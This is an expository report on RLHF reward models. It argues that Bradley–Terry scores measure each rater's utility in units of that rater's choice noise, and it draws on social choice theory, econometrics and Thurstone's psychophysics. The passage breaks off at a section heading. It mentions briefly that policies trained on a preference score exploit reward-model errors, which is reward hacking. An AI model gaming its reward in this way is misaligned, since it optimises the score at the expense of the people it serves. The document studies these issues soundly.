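# Choice noise as the unit of utility in reward models trained on comparisons

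## Comparisons, utilities and reward models

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models on tasks where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as writing a poem or explaining something in a kind tone. To build a reward model, developers usually ask many people to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, collect many thousands of these choices, and fit a scoring function that predicts them. The whole procedure, from collecting the choices to training the language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

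People disagree about which response is better, but a reward model gives each response a single score. It therefore has to combine different people's preferences into one ranking, a problem scholars have argued about since at least the eighteenth century. Utilitarians propose adding up everyone's utility. This requires a common unit, and it is far from obvious that people's choices can provide one.

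### From choices to scores

In this literature, a rater is a person who says which of two AI responses is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check. The rater preferred the second answer, and the training example consists of the user's prompt, the preferred response and the other response.

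Developers ask for comparisons because raters can often recognise a good answer that they could not write themselves. Many rating interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

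The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Write $r(x)$ for the score of response $x$, leaving the prompt out of the notation. The model sets the probability that a rater chooses $x$ over $y$ at

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(x)-r(y)))}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A reward gap (the difference between the two scores) of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula also converts a choice frequency into a gap, which is the logarithm of the odds. If raters choose $x$ three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

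To fit the scores, the developer minimises a log-loss. Number the comparisons $k = 1, \dots, n$, and let $w_k$ be the chosen response and $l_k$ the rejected one. The loss is

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(w_k \text{ over } l_k).$$

A comparison adds 0.69 to the sum if the reward model gives it even odds, 0.05 if the model predicts it correctly with a gap of 3, and 3.05 if the model gets it wrong with a gap of 3, so confident errors add the most. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, describes the result as logistic regression on reward differences.

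The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a raw score of 7 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about reward models in general use.

The loss also contains no index for raters. This is pooled training, which fits one reward function to the comparisons of many raters without recording who made which. Suppose the data hold 100 comparisons of the same two responses, and $x$ won 75 of them. A sufficiently flexible reward model fits a gap of about 1.1, whether 100 people answered once each or one person answered 100 times. Liu and colleagues write the likelihood in this pooled form, even though they stress that raters differ. Lambert asks how to combine labelers who disagree but doesn't settle the question.

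Once the reward model is trained, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the expected score of its responses. The objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number $\tau$, for moving far from the original model's behaviour, because a language model trained on the score alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### How common this is in 2026

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons is very common, though it now covers a smaller part of training than it once did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that the Bradley–Terry formulation "dominates current practice" among reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used it for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and the Bradley–Terry model fitted to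 those rankings supplied the main reward. The team also tried signals from users' behaviour, such as whether someone carried on the conversation, but gave them a secondary role because they stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

For mathematics and code, developers now prefer rewards that a program can verify. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, has eight stages and puts RLHF last, on the grounds that a preference reward is the easiest kind to game and the model should spend the least time exposed to it. The RLHF stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) follows a similar order, with RLHF as a separate stage after the training on verifiable rewards. This leaves comparison-trained rewards mostly for open-ended tasks, where people's preferences are the only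 standard.

Some developers have moved away from Bradley–Terry. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement, and cited evidence that such models generalise better. The model still learned from human preference data, but its training signal included helpfulness scores as well as rankings, so an argument about the units of a Bradley–Terry score applies to it less directly.

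The share of choices that come from people is harder to determine. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference data often come from the judgments of other language models, and Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and model choices for the latest models. People certainly still make some of the choices, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

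### Utility, its zero and its unit

A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. How much information the number carries depends on which transformations preserve its meaning.

Ordinal utility represents only the order of someone's preferences. If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the utilities 3, 2, 1 describe those preferences as well as 1000, 2, 1 or any other numbers in the same order. Cardinal utility also represents the relative sizes of the differences. For example, the step from tea to coffee might be worth twice the step from water to tea. Both assignments above would then be wrong, but in a correct assignment we could still replace every utility $u$ by $au + b$, with $a$ positive, because this doesn't change the ratio of the two steps.

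Changing $b$ moves the scale's zero, and changing $a$ changes its unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, but if Monday's temperature rise was twice Tuesday's on one scale, it was also twice Tuesday's on the other. A Bradley–Terry score has an arbitrary zero, as adding 10 to every score showed. Its unit is not arbitrary in the same way, because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities (a gap of 1 becomes 2, and 73% becomes 88%). Something about the raters' behaviour must therefore fix the unit.

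The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates two kinds of comparison between people, those of levels (is Ana better off than Ben?) and those of units (does Ana gain more than Ben loses?). In the wider literature, "interpersonal comparison" covers both. Only comparisons of units matter for reward models, so from here on this report uses the term to mean a statement that one person gains or loses more utility than another.

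### Why a sum needs a common unit but no common zero

Let $u_i(x)$ be person $i$'s utility from option $x$. The utilitarian rule ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ when

$$\sum_i u_i(x) \ge \sum_i u_i(y), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \sum_i \left[u_i(x) - u_i(y)\right] \ge 0.$$

The second form contains only each person's gain or loss. If we add 50 to all of Ben's utilities, the 50 cancels inside his bracket, so each person's utility scale can have its own zero point.

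Units do not cancel. Suppose that moving from $y$ to $x$ gives Ana 3 units and costs Ben 2. The sum is +1 and $x$ wins. Now multiply all of Ben's utilities by 2. His order of preference is the same as before, and so is the ratio of any two of his gains, but his loss has become 4, the sum is −1, and $y$ wins. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states the requirement exactly: the utilitarian ranking survives if we replace every $u_i$ by $a u_i + b_i$, where each person may have their own $b_i$ but everyone must share the same $a$. (Other rules need other information. A rule that ranks options by the position of the worst-off person needs comparable levels and can do without a common unit.)

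A rule that uses cardinal utilities generally still needs a way to compare Ana's unit with Ben's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains why, for rules that use only people's utilities from the options in question. Without such comparisons, the ranking must stay the same whenever we rescale and shift each person's utilities separately. If an option better for everyone must also rank higher, and small changes in utility must never make the ranking jump, the only rules left are dictatorships, which follow one fixed person's utilities and ignore everyone else's. The intuition is that stretching one person's scale can make that person's loss as large or as small as we like next to another's gain, so a rule that must ignore all such stretching can't weigh the two against each other.

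### Why choices seemed unable to supply the unit

Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory, wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his view to neoclassical economists such as Vilfredo Pareto, Lionel Robbins, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson.

Choices alone don't show how the size of one person's utilities compares with another's. If Ben picks $y$ over $x$, we learn that $u_{\text{Ben}}(y)$ exceeds $u_{\text{Ben}}(x)$, but he would still pick $y$ if all his utilities were multiplied by a thousand. Choices between gambles tell us more. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. If such a person is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of coffee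 or water, then the utility of tea is halfway between the utilities of coffee and water. This makes utility cardinal, but it fixes only the ratios between one person's utility gaps, and the constant $a$ remains free for each person. Someone who had watched every choice that Ana and Ben would ever make, including choices between gambles, could not tell from those choices alone whether Ben cares a thousand times as much as Ana about everything. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when cardinal utilities replace ordinal ones, as long as they can't be compared across people.

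Most social choice theorists no longer consider this conclusive. Sen argued that a planner may legitimately use information about welfare beyond people's preference orderings. Others would let the ranking of two options depend on other options, which Arrow's framework forbids. Baccelli replies, persuasively, that this second approach reintroduces interpersonal comparisons under another description. Neither response shows that choices determine a common unit without a further assumption about how people compare.

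The classical argument assumes that people choose consistently, but raters don't, and they may change their answer when asked to repeat a close comparison. The Bradley–Terry model depends entirely on how often the answer changes, which is extra information that Arrow's framework leaves out.

### The question

Some notation makes it possible to separate what raters value from how they choose:

- $u_i(x) - u_i(y)$ is rater $i$'s **utility gap**: how much more the rater values $x$ than $y$, whatever their choices look like.
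- $s_i$ is rater $i$'s **noise scale**, the size of the random component in the rater's choices. A larger $s_i$ means less consistent choices.
- $r(x) - r(y)$ is the **reward gap**, which the developer can read off the fitted model. Nobody observes the other two quantities directly.

Pooled training combines the choices of people who may want opposite things into one reward gap for each pair of responses, and the language model then shifts towards the response with the higher reward. The training loss contains no explicit sum of utilities, but the reward gap in effect takes the place of the utilitarian's sum. A developer can adjust $\tau$ to undo a rescaling of all the scores together, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. This adjustment cannot correct a reward model that has magnified Ana's preferences and shrunk Ben's.

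When a reward model adds up people's preferences, the noise in each person's own choices is the candidate unit for that person's utility that follows from the mathematics. This noise is closely related to what psychologists call the just noticeable difference.

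## Why a fitted reward is measured in units of choice noise

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from a simple account of how people choose, which economists call the random utility model. A rater values response $x$ at $u(x)$, but at the moment of choice a random error $e(x)$ shifts that value up or down, and a separate error $e(y)$ shifts the value of $y$. The rater picks $x$ when

$$u(x)+e(x) > u(y)+e(y).$$

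The error might occur because the rater misread a sentence or was tired. Each comparison has a new error, so the same rater can pick $x$ today and $y$ tomorrow without any change in $u$.

### From random errors to choice probabilities

Let the utility gap be $g = u(x)-u(y)$. The rater picks $x$ when $e(y) < e(x) + g$, so the probability of that choice depends on $g$ and on the distribution of the errors. The Bradley–Terry model follows if both errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With noise scale $s$, an error falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t/s})$.

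Suppose first that $e(x)$ happens to equal $t$. The rater then picks $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+g)/s})$. Averaging over all the values that $e(x)$ can take gives

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(t+g)/s}\right)\cdot \frac{1}{s}\,e^{-t/s}\exp\!\left(-e^{-t/s}\right)dt.$$

Substituting $z = e^{-t/s}$ turns this into an elementary integral:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \int_0^\infty e^{-z\left(1+e^{-g/s}\right)}dz = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/s}}.$$

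This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $g/s$ in the place of the reward gap. If one rater supplies all the comparisons and the reward model fits them perfectly, then

$$r(x)-r(y) = \frac{u(x)-u(y)}{s}.$$

The fitted reward therefore measures the rater's utility in **noise units**, so a difference in reward equals the utility gap divided by the rater's noise scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, one noise unit is one logit, an increase of 1 in the log-odds.

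The Gumbel distribution isn't essential. If each error is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the two errors is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Statisticians call this the probit model and the Gumbel version the logit model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats both as cases of one general model, in which an increasing curve $F$ turns reward gaps into probabilities and the shape of $F$ encodes the noise. In the logit and probit models alike, the size of the noise divides the utility gap.

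*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same two formulas from different assumptions. Each annotator has a fixed bias for or against each response, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the comparison. A 75% choice frequency then means that three annotators in four would always choose $x$, whereas in the derivation above it means that a single rater chooses $x$ three times in four. If each person judges a pair only once, the pooled frequencies look the same under both sets of assumptions. In this report, $s$ is always the scale of the noise in a single rater's choices, so estimating it requires repeated choices on the same pair, or at least many choices, by the same rater.

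### Converting choice frequencies into gaps

The table gives the gap that each choice frequency implies. The logit column is in noise units, and the probit column is in standard deviations of the difference between the two errors.

| Share of choices for $x$ | Odds | Logit gap, $g/s$ | Probit gap, $g/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
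| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| 88.1% | 7.4 to 1 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 3.09 |

(The 75% row matters most for the comparison with psychology, because 75% is the usual threshold for a just noticeable difference.)

The two columns differ mainly by a constant factor. According to TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter of an online handbook for transport modellers, a Gumbel error has variance $\pi^2 s^2/6$ in the notation used here. The difference between two such errors has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is about $1.81s$. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, accordingly find that a logit curve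 with its gaps multiplied by 1.8 almost coincides with the standard probit curve. The two curves differ by at most about two percentage points.

When probabilities are converted back into reward gaps, the logit and probit models match less closely for near-unanimous choices. The logit gap is 1.6 times the probit gap at 60%, but 2.2 times at 99.9%. Moving from 75% to 99.9% multiplies the logit gap by 6.3 and the probit gap by 4.6, so the assumed shape of the noise affects how large a strong preference appears relative to a weak one.

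### Why more comparisons do not help

Multiply all of a rater's utilities by some positive number $c$, and multiply the noise scale by $c$ as well. Every error is then $c$ times as large, and the rater picks $x$ when

$$c\,u(x)+c\,e(x) > c\,u(y)+c\,e(y).$$

Multiplying a rater's utilities and noise scale by the same positive constant $c$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the $c$ cancels. Every individual choice also stays the same if the underlying random draws are the same. For example, a rater with a utility gap of 2 and a noise scale of 1 picks $x$ 88.1% of the time, and so does a rater with a utility gap of 1 and a noise scale of 0.5. The first rater cares twice as much, but a developer would fit a reward gap of 2 to both, even with a billion choices from each.

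Statisticians say that the data do not identify $u$ and $s$ separately. *Binary Choice*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL, points out that because the multiplier is arbitrary, a modeller can assume any variance for the errors without contradicting the data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about language-model training, where binary choices identify only the "standardized reward gap".

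Collecting more comparisons can't separate the size of a quality gap from the amount of noise in the choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters whose noise the experimenter can adjust. Doubling the noise has the same effect on choices as halving every difference in quality. It takes the square root of the odds, so a pair that the simulated rater labels correctly 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) becomes one that it labels correctly 75% of the time (3 to 1). The paper's training method got worse when the noise doubled, as expected, because each noisy label carries less information. More labels can make up for that loss, but the experimenters knew whether a frequency of 75% came from a large gap with a lot of noise or a small gap with little only because they had set both numbers.

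Other hidden quantities can affect the fitted reward in the same way. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters with limited attention and proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate the reward from the rater's attention and default biases. If a rater picks each of two responses about equally often, Bradley–Terry assigns them nearly equal scores, even if the responses are very different and the rater only skimmed them.

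Choice frequencies still contain more information than an order of preference. Suppose a rater picks $x$ over $y$ 88.1% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 73.1% of the time. The gaps are 2 and 1 noise units. If the noise scale $s$ was the same in both comparisons, the rater's utility gap between $x$ and $y$ is twice the gap between $y$ and $z$, whatever the value of $s$. So noisy choices give a cardinal utility without asking the rater to choose between gambles, but they leave its overall size open, and measuring in noise units fixes that size by convention.

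### Setting the noise scale to one

Most machine-learning papers write the Bradley–Terry formula without $s$, which amounts to setting $s = 1$. Some make this step explicit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from two responses with random quality scores, assumes that the difference between the scores follows a logistic distribution, and derives a choice probability that depends on the mean difference divided by the scale. It then assumes that the scale is 1, which gives Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues write that the noise constants can be "absorbed in the utility values".

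With a single rater, this is only a choice of unit. Stretching a utility function from the range 0–1 to 0–10 changes the probabilities that the standard Bradley–Terry model predicts. Wang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and add a parameter $\beta$ (equal to $1/s$) to correct for it. The correction matters when the utility scale is fixed beforehand, as in their simulations. A developer fitting the scores from scratch doesn't need $\beta$, because fitting already scales the scores to match the choice frequencies.

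Setting the noise scale to 1 means something else when there are several raters. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give each of $n$ annotators a separate utility function but the same Gumbel scale, which they set to 1 "for simplicity", and then average the annotators' choice probabilities. This can be read as a factual assumption that all the annotators are equally noisy, which could easily be false, or as a definition of each annotator's utility in that annotator's own noise units. The second reading is always possible, since a hesitant annotator then gets a flatter utility function.

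Dong and colleagues' results hold under both readings, because they concern how well a single reward can fit the pooled choice probabilities, and those probabilities depend only on the ratios $g_i/s_i$. But under the second reading, the numbers can't be treated as measuring how much different people care on a common scale. This is easy to miss because $u_i$ is written the same way in both cases.

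### The same problem in econometrics

For decades, econometricians have fitted random utility models to choices between things like cars, travel routes and household appliances. These models usually treat an option's utility as a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights, or coefficients, that show how strongly each attribute affects choices. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire explains that the data determine only the product of each coefficient and a scale parameter, which is the inverse of the noise scale. Researchers therefore set the scale parameter to 1. Bierlaire warns that being unable to identify the parameter "does not mean that it does not exist", which is equally true for reward models.

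Choice noise makes it hard to compare coefficients between groups. Suppose a logit model fitted to commuters in one city gives a coefficient of −0.10 for each minute of travel and −0.50 for each dollar of fare, while in a second city the coefficients are −0.05 and −0.25. People in the first city may care twice as much about both time and money, but the same numbers would appear if the two cities had identical preferences and choices in the second were twice as noisy. A company that ignored this second possibility could wrongly conclude that customers with noisy choices care little about time and fares.

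Ratios of coefficients within one group avoid the problem, because the noise scale cancels. People in both cities value a minute at 20 cents, but this ratio does not show whether either a minute or a dollar matters more to people in one city than in the other.

Some researchers have tried to estimate the noise and the preferences separately. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) took up the argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is really a scale effect, in which all of a person's coefficients move up or down together because some people choose more randomly than others. It proposed a model with one term for scale and another for tastes, and fitted it and simpler alternatives to ten datasets. Many researchers then reported that they had separated scale from tastes.

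*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) argues that the choice models it examines do not separate differences in taste from differences in noise. Suppose person $n$'s utility is $\alpha_n x + \varepsilon/\sigma_n$, where $x$ is an attribute of the option, $\alpha_n$ is the person's taste for it, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and a larger $\sigma_n$ means less noise. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying through by $\sigma_n$ gives $(\alpha_n\sigma_n)x + \varepsilon$ without changing any choice. Choices therefore depend only on the product $\alpha_n\sigma_n$.

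In their example, people choose energy-efficient appliances. Those who respond strongly to rebates might also respond strongly to cheap loans because they like both, while people who dislike borrowing might lower the correlation. Differences in how noisy people's choices are would add a positive correlation. If a researcher estimates an overall correlation of 0.3, they can't tell from the data how much of it comes from preferences and how much from noise.

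A statistical package will still print separate estimates of scale and taste, because it assumes a distribution for each. Hess and Train point out that if the modeller assumes scale is log-normal and taste is normal, the "scale" estimate picks up whatever variation looks more log-normal than normal. I think this rules out reading such an estimate as a measurement of noise. If the modeller instead assumes that everyone has the same tastes, any overall difference in coefficients must come from noise, but that assumption is a poor starting point when the purpose is to combine the preferences of people who disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this approach to reward modelling, adapting the econometric scale model to raters of AI responses.

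Hess and Train also define noise to include every influence on a choice that the researcher has left out of the model. A commuter who always takes the scenic route looks erratic to a researcher who recorded only time and fare. Similarly, a rater who cares a lot about something the reward model can't represent will look inconsistent, and the fitted reward gaps for everything else will shrink.

### Why rescaling matters between people but not within one person

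The penalty, weighted by $\tau$, that keeps the language model close to its starting point is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the original probability of a response. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of response $x$ to some prompt, the new probability that best balances reward against penalty is proportional to

$$\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\tau}\right).$$

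For a single rater, $r(x)$ is $u(x)/s$ plus a constant, so the exponent contains $u(x)/(s\tau)$. The noise scale $s$ and the penalty weight $\tau$ appear only as a product, and the developer controls only $\tau$.

Suppose the original model gives two responses equal probability and the rater's utilities for them differ by 2. With $s = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the trained model gives the better response with odds of 7.4 to 1. If the rater had been twice as noisy ($s = 2$), the fitted gap would have been 1 and the odds only 2.7 to 1. Halving the penalty $\tau$ would restore the odds to 7.4 to 1. The developer doesn't need to know $s$ and can try several values of $\tau$ and keep the one that gives the best behaviour.

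*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds the same trade-off in direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The usual tuning parameter in this method is the penalty weight divided by the annotators' noise scale, so a high value can reflect either a strong penalty or consistent annotators.

Even for one person, a single $\tau$ can correct for choice noise only if the noise scale is the same on every prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* lets the scale vary from prompt to prompt. If a rater judges short jokes consistently but long legal answers erratically, equal utility gaps produce smaller reward gaps on the legal prompts, and training changes the model less there.

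With several people, the trouble goes deeper. Suppose, as a simplification, that the final reward gap were the sum of the raters' gaps in noise units:

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{s_i}.$$

Adding raters' utility gaps in noise units divides each rater's gap by that rater's own noise scale, $s_i$, so a rater with half the noise gets twice the weight for the same utility gap. Changing $\tau$ rescales the whole sum and leaves these relative weights unchanged. To recover the sum of the original utility gaps, the developer would have to multiply each rater's term by $s_i$, which the developer can't infer from the choices. Pooled training combines probabilities instead of adding gaps, but it too depends on each rater's utilities only through the ratios of utility gaps to $s_i$.

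Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. This holds if there is a true reward to transform. When raters disagree, their weights help determine the order, and changing one person's unit can change which response ranks first. Anyone who defends the order that noise units produce needs a reason to think that a person's noise is the right measure of their utility.

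## Just noticeable differences and Thurstone's scaling

Nineteenth-century psychologists used the inconsistency of people's judgments as a unit of measurement. They wanted to measure sensations, such as how heavy a weight feels. They couldn't measure these directly, but they could count how often someone told two weights apart.

### Weber's thresholds and Fechner's scale

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber studied how much heavier an object has to be before people notice the difference. The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest difference that a person detects with a fixed probability, usually 75%. Someone who feels no difference must guess and will be right half the time, so 75% is halfway between guessing and certainty.

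According to Weber's law, the JND is proportional to the size of the stimulus. A person who can just tell 105 grams from 100 should need 210 grams to notice a change from 200. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone pointed out that the 75% criterion is only customary. His *Three Psychophysical Laws* restates Weber's law for any frequency of correct answers except 0% and 100%. In this version, the ratio between two stimuli that people tell apart with a given frequency is always the same.

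Gustav Fechner turned Weber's result into a scale of sensation in 1860. Textbooks usually explain the scale as a sum of JNDs. Let $C$ be the ratio between two stimuli that are one JND apart. Starting from a stimulus $R_0$, one JND up is $CR_0$, two JNDs up is $C^2R_0$, and the number of JNDs between $R_0$ and a larger stimulus $R$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(R/R_0)}{\log C}.$$

With $C = 1.05$, about 14 JNDs separate 100 grams from 200, and another 14 separate 200 grams from 400. If every JND adds the same amount of sensation, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, which is Fechner's law.

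Fechner may not have reasoned this way. Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that neither of his two derivations uses JNDs and that both are mathematically valid. They add that if Weber's law also holds, the dissimilarity between two stimuli is roughly proportional to the number of JNDs between them. Weber's law relates only weights and frequencies of correct answers, so treating all JNDs as equal amounts of sensation is an extra assumption.

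### Equally often noticed differences

In the early 1890s James McKeen Cattell and George Fullerton collected more than 20,000 judgments of movements, weights and lights. They report in *The Psychophysics of Movement* that asking people directly for a just noticeable difference worked badly. When an observer tried to mark off a distance just greater than 500 millimetres, the average excess was 60.1 millimetres in one group of 100 trials and 21.5 in another, though the scatter of the attempts hardly changed (9.8 and 8.9 millimetres). People who thought they could perceive the smallest differences tended to be the worst observers.

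Cattell and Fullerton therefore preferred to measure discrimination by the difference that an observer judges correctly 75% of the time. For weights of about 100 grams, this difference ranged from 5 to 8.2 grams across nine observers and averaged 6.2.

Experiments on just noticeable differences found no sharp threshold below which people notice nothing. Cattell's *On Errors of Observation* describes 3,000 trials with lifted weights in which the observers felt doubtful 23% of the time. When they guessed anyway, they were right 62.5% of the time. Cattell concluded that the chance of a correct answer rises smoothly with the difference, and that picking one point on the curve as "just noticeable" is arbitrary.

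Psychologists later named a rule for building scales after the two men. The Fullerton–Cattell rule says that differences noticed equally often are equal, unless people always or never notice them. The exception is necessary because once people notice a difference 100% of the time, enlarging it can't raise the frequency. Unanimous choices cause the same difficulty in reward models.

The name is misleading because Cattell rejected the idea behind the rule. He and Fullerton wrote that their methods measure an error of observation, which is a physical quantity, and do not directly measure anything mental, though Fullerton withheld full agreement with this part in a footnote. Cattell argued that an experimenter can raise or lower a person's error in many ways without much changing how intense the sensation seems. Attention and training, for instance, affect the error. The same objection applies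 to noise units, because a tired rater may choose less consistently without caring less about the answer.

Their data also show how much a scale built from JNDs depends on the way noise changes with the stimulus. When five observers tried to repeat a pull on a spring gauge with the same force, the average error rose from 0.19 kilograms for a 2-kilogram pull to 0.46 kilograms for a 16-kilogram pull. Under Weber's law, the error would have grown eightfold. Cattell proposed instead that errors tend to grow with the square root of the stimulus. If they do, counting JNDs gives a scale that follows the square root of the force rather than its logarithm.

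### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment uses only how often people make the same choice. It needs no physical scale or correct answer, so it can apply to preferences between handwriting samples as well as to judgments of which weight is heavier. It can also apply to the choices used to train a reward model. In these comparisons, "noticing" a difference means preferring one item consistently, rather than just seeing that the two differ. A rater may see at once that two essays differ and still waver over which is better.

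In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone argues that JNDs exist only because people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. The apparent quality of specimen 1 varies from one look to the next around a typical value $S_1$, with a standard deviation $\sigma_1$ that Thurstone calls its discriminal dispersion. Specimen 2 has a typical value $S_2$ and a dispersion $\sigma_2$, and the two fluctuations may have a correlation $r$. The observer prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

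The difference between the two apparent qualities has mean $S_1 - S_2$ and variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2$. Let $x_{12}$ be the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of choices for specimen 1, so that 50% gives 0 and 75% gives 0.67. Then

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

For a single observer, Thurstone made the normal curve part of the scale's definition by spacing the specimens so that their fluctuations were normally distributed. He thought experiments could test this definition, because the spacing should be the same whichever specimen's fluctuations the experimenter uses. He said that assuming a flat distribution leads to large discrepancies with the observed proportions.

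The full equation has too many unknowns to solve unless $r$ is the same for every pair. If it is, five specimens are enough, because their ten pairs give ten equations in nine unknowns (four scale values, four dispersions and $r$). The fifth specimen adds no unknowns because its scale value is set as the zero and its dispersion as the unit. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone calls the dispersion of one stimulus "the natural unit for psychological measurement". So the general version of his law, like the fitted reward, uses noise as its unit.

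Thurstone lists five cases that differ in their assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that the fluctuations are uncorrelated and that every specimen has the same dispersion. With that dispersion as the unit, the law becomes

$$S_1-S_2=\sqrt{2}\,x_{12}.$$

A preference frequency of 75% then means a gap of 0.95 units. This is the probit model in different notation, and replacing the normal curve with a logistic one turns it into the Bradley–Terry model.

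Both assumptions can fail. A generous mood may raise an observer's opinion of both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast can make it negative, because seeing one specimen as unusually fine can make the other look worse. Thurstone expected these effects to be small for complex specimens such as handwriting. He was more worried about assuming equal dispersions, and wrote that nobody should do so without an experimental test.

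### When equally often noticed differences are unequal

In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) gives a counterexample to the Fullerton–Cattell rule, which he associates with Edward Thorndike's scales for handwriting and children's drawings. Suppose three handwriting samples, A, B and C, are increasingly hard to judge, with B's dispersion 1.5 times A's and C's 1.5 times B's. Suppose also that B's typical quality is above A's by one of A's dispersions, and C's is above B's by one of B's dispersions. Judges then prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the gap from B to C is 1.5 times the gap from A to B.

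In a second example, B and C have the same typical quality, but C is much harder to judge. Both are better than A. Thurstone estimates that B would beat A in 90 or 95% of comparisons and C would beat A in only 70 or 80%, while B and C would each win half of the comparisons between them.

A Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these three win rates. Beating A 90% of the time puts B 2.20 logits above A, and beating A 75% of the time puts C 1.10 logits above A. B should then be 1.10 logits above C and beat it 75% of the time, but B beats C only half the time. A reward model that gives each response one score can only fit these win rates approximately, and it can score a hard-to-judge response below an equally good one that is easy to judge.

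Differences in noise between responses can be detected in one person's choices. But choices cannot separate a rater's noise scale from the overall size of their utilities, so raters can differ in noise without any sign of it in their choices.

### One judge many times, or many judges once

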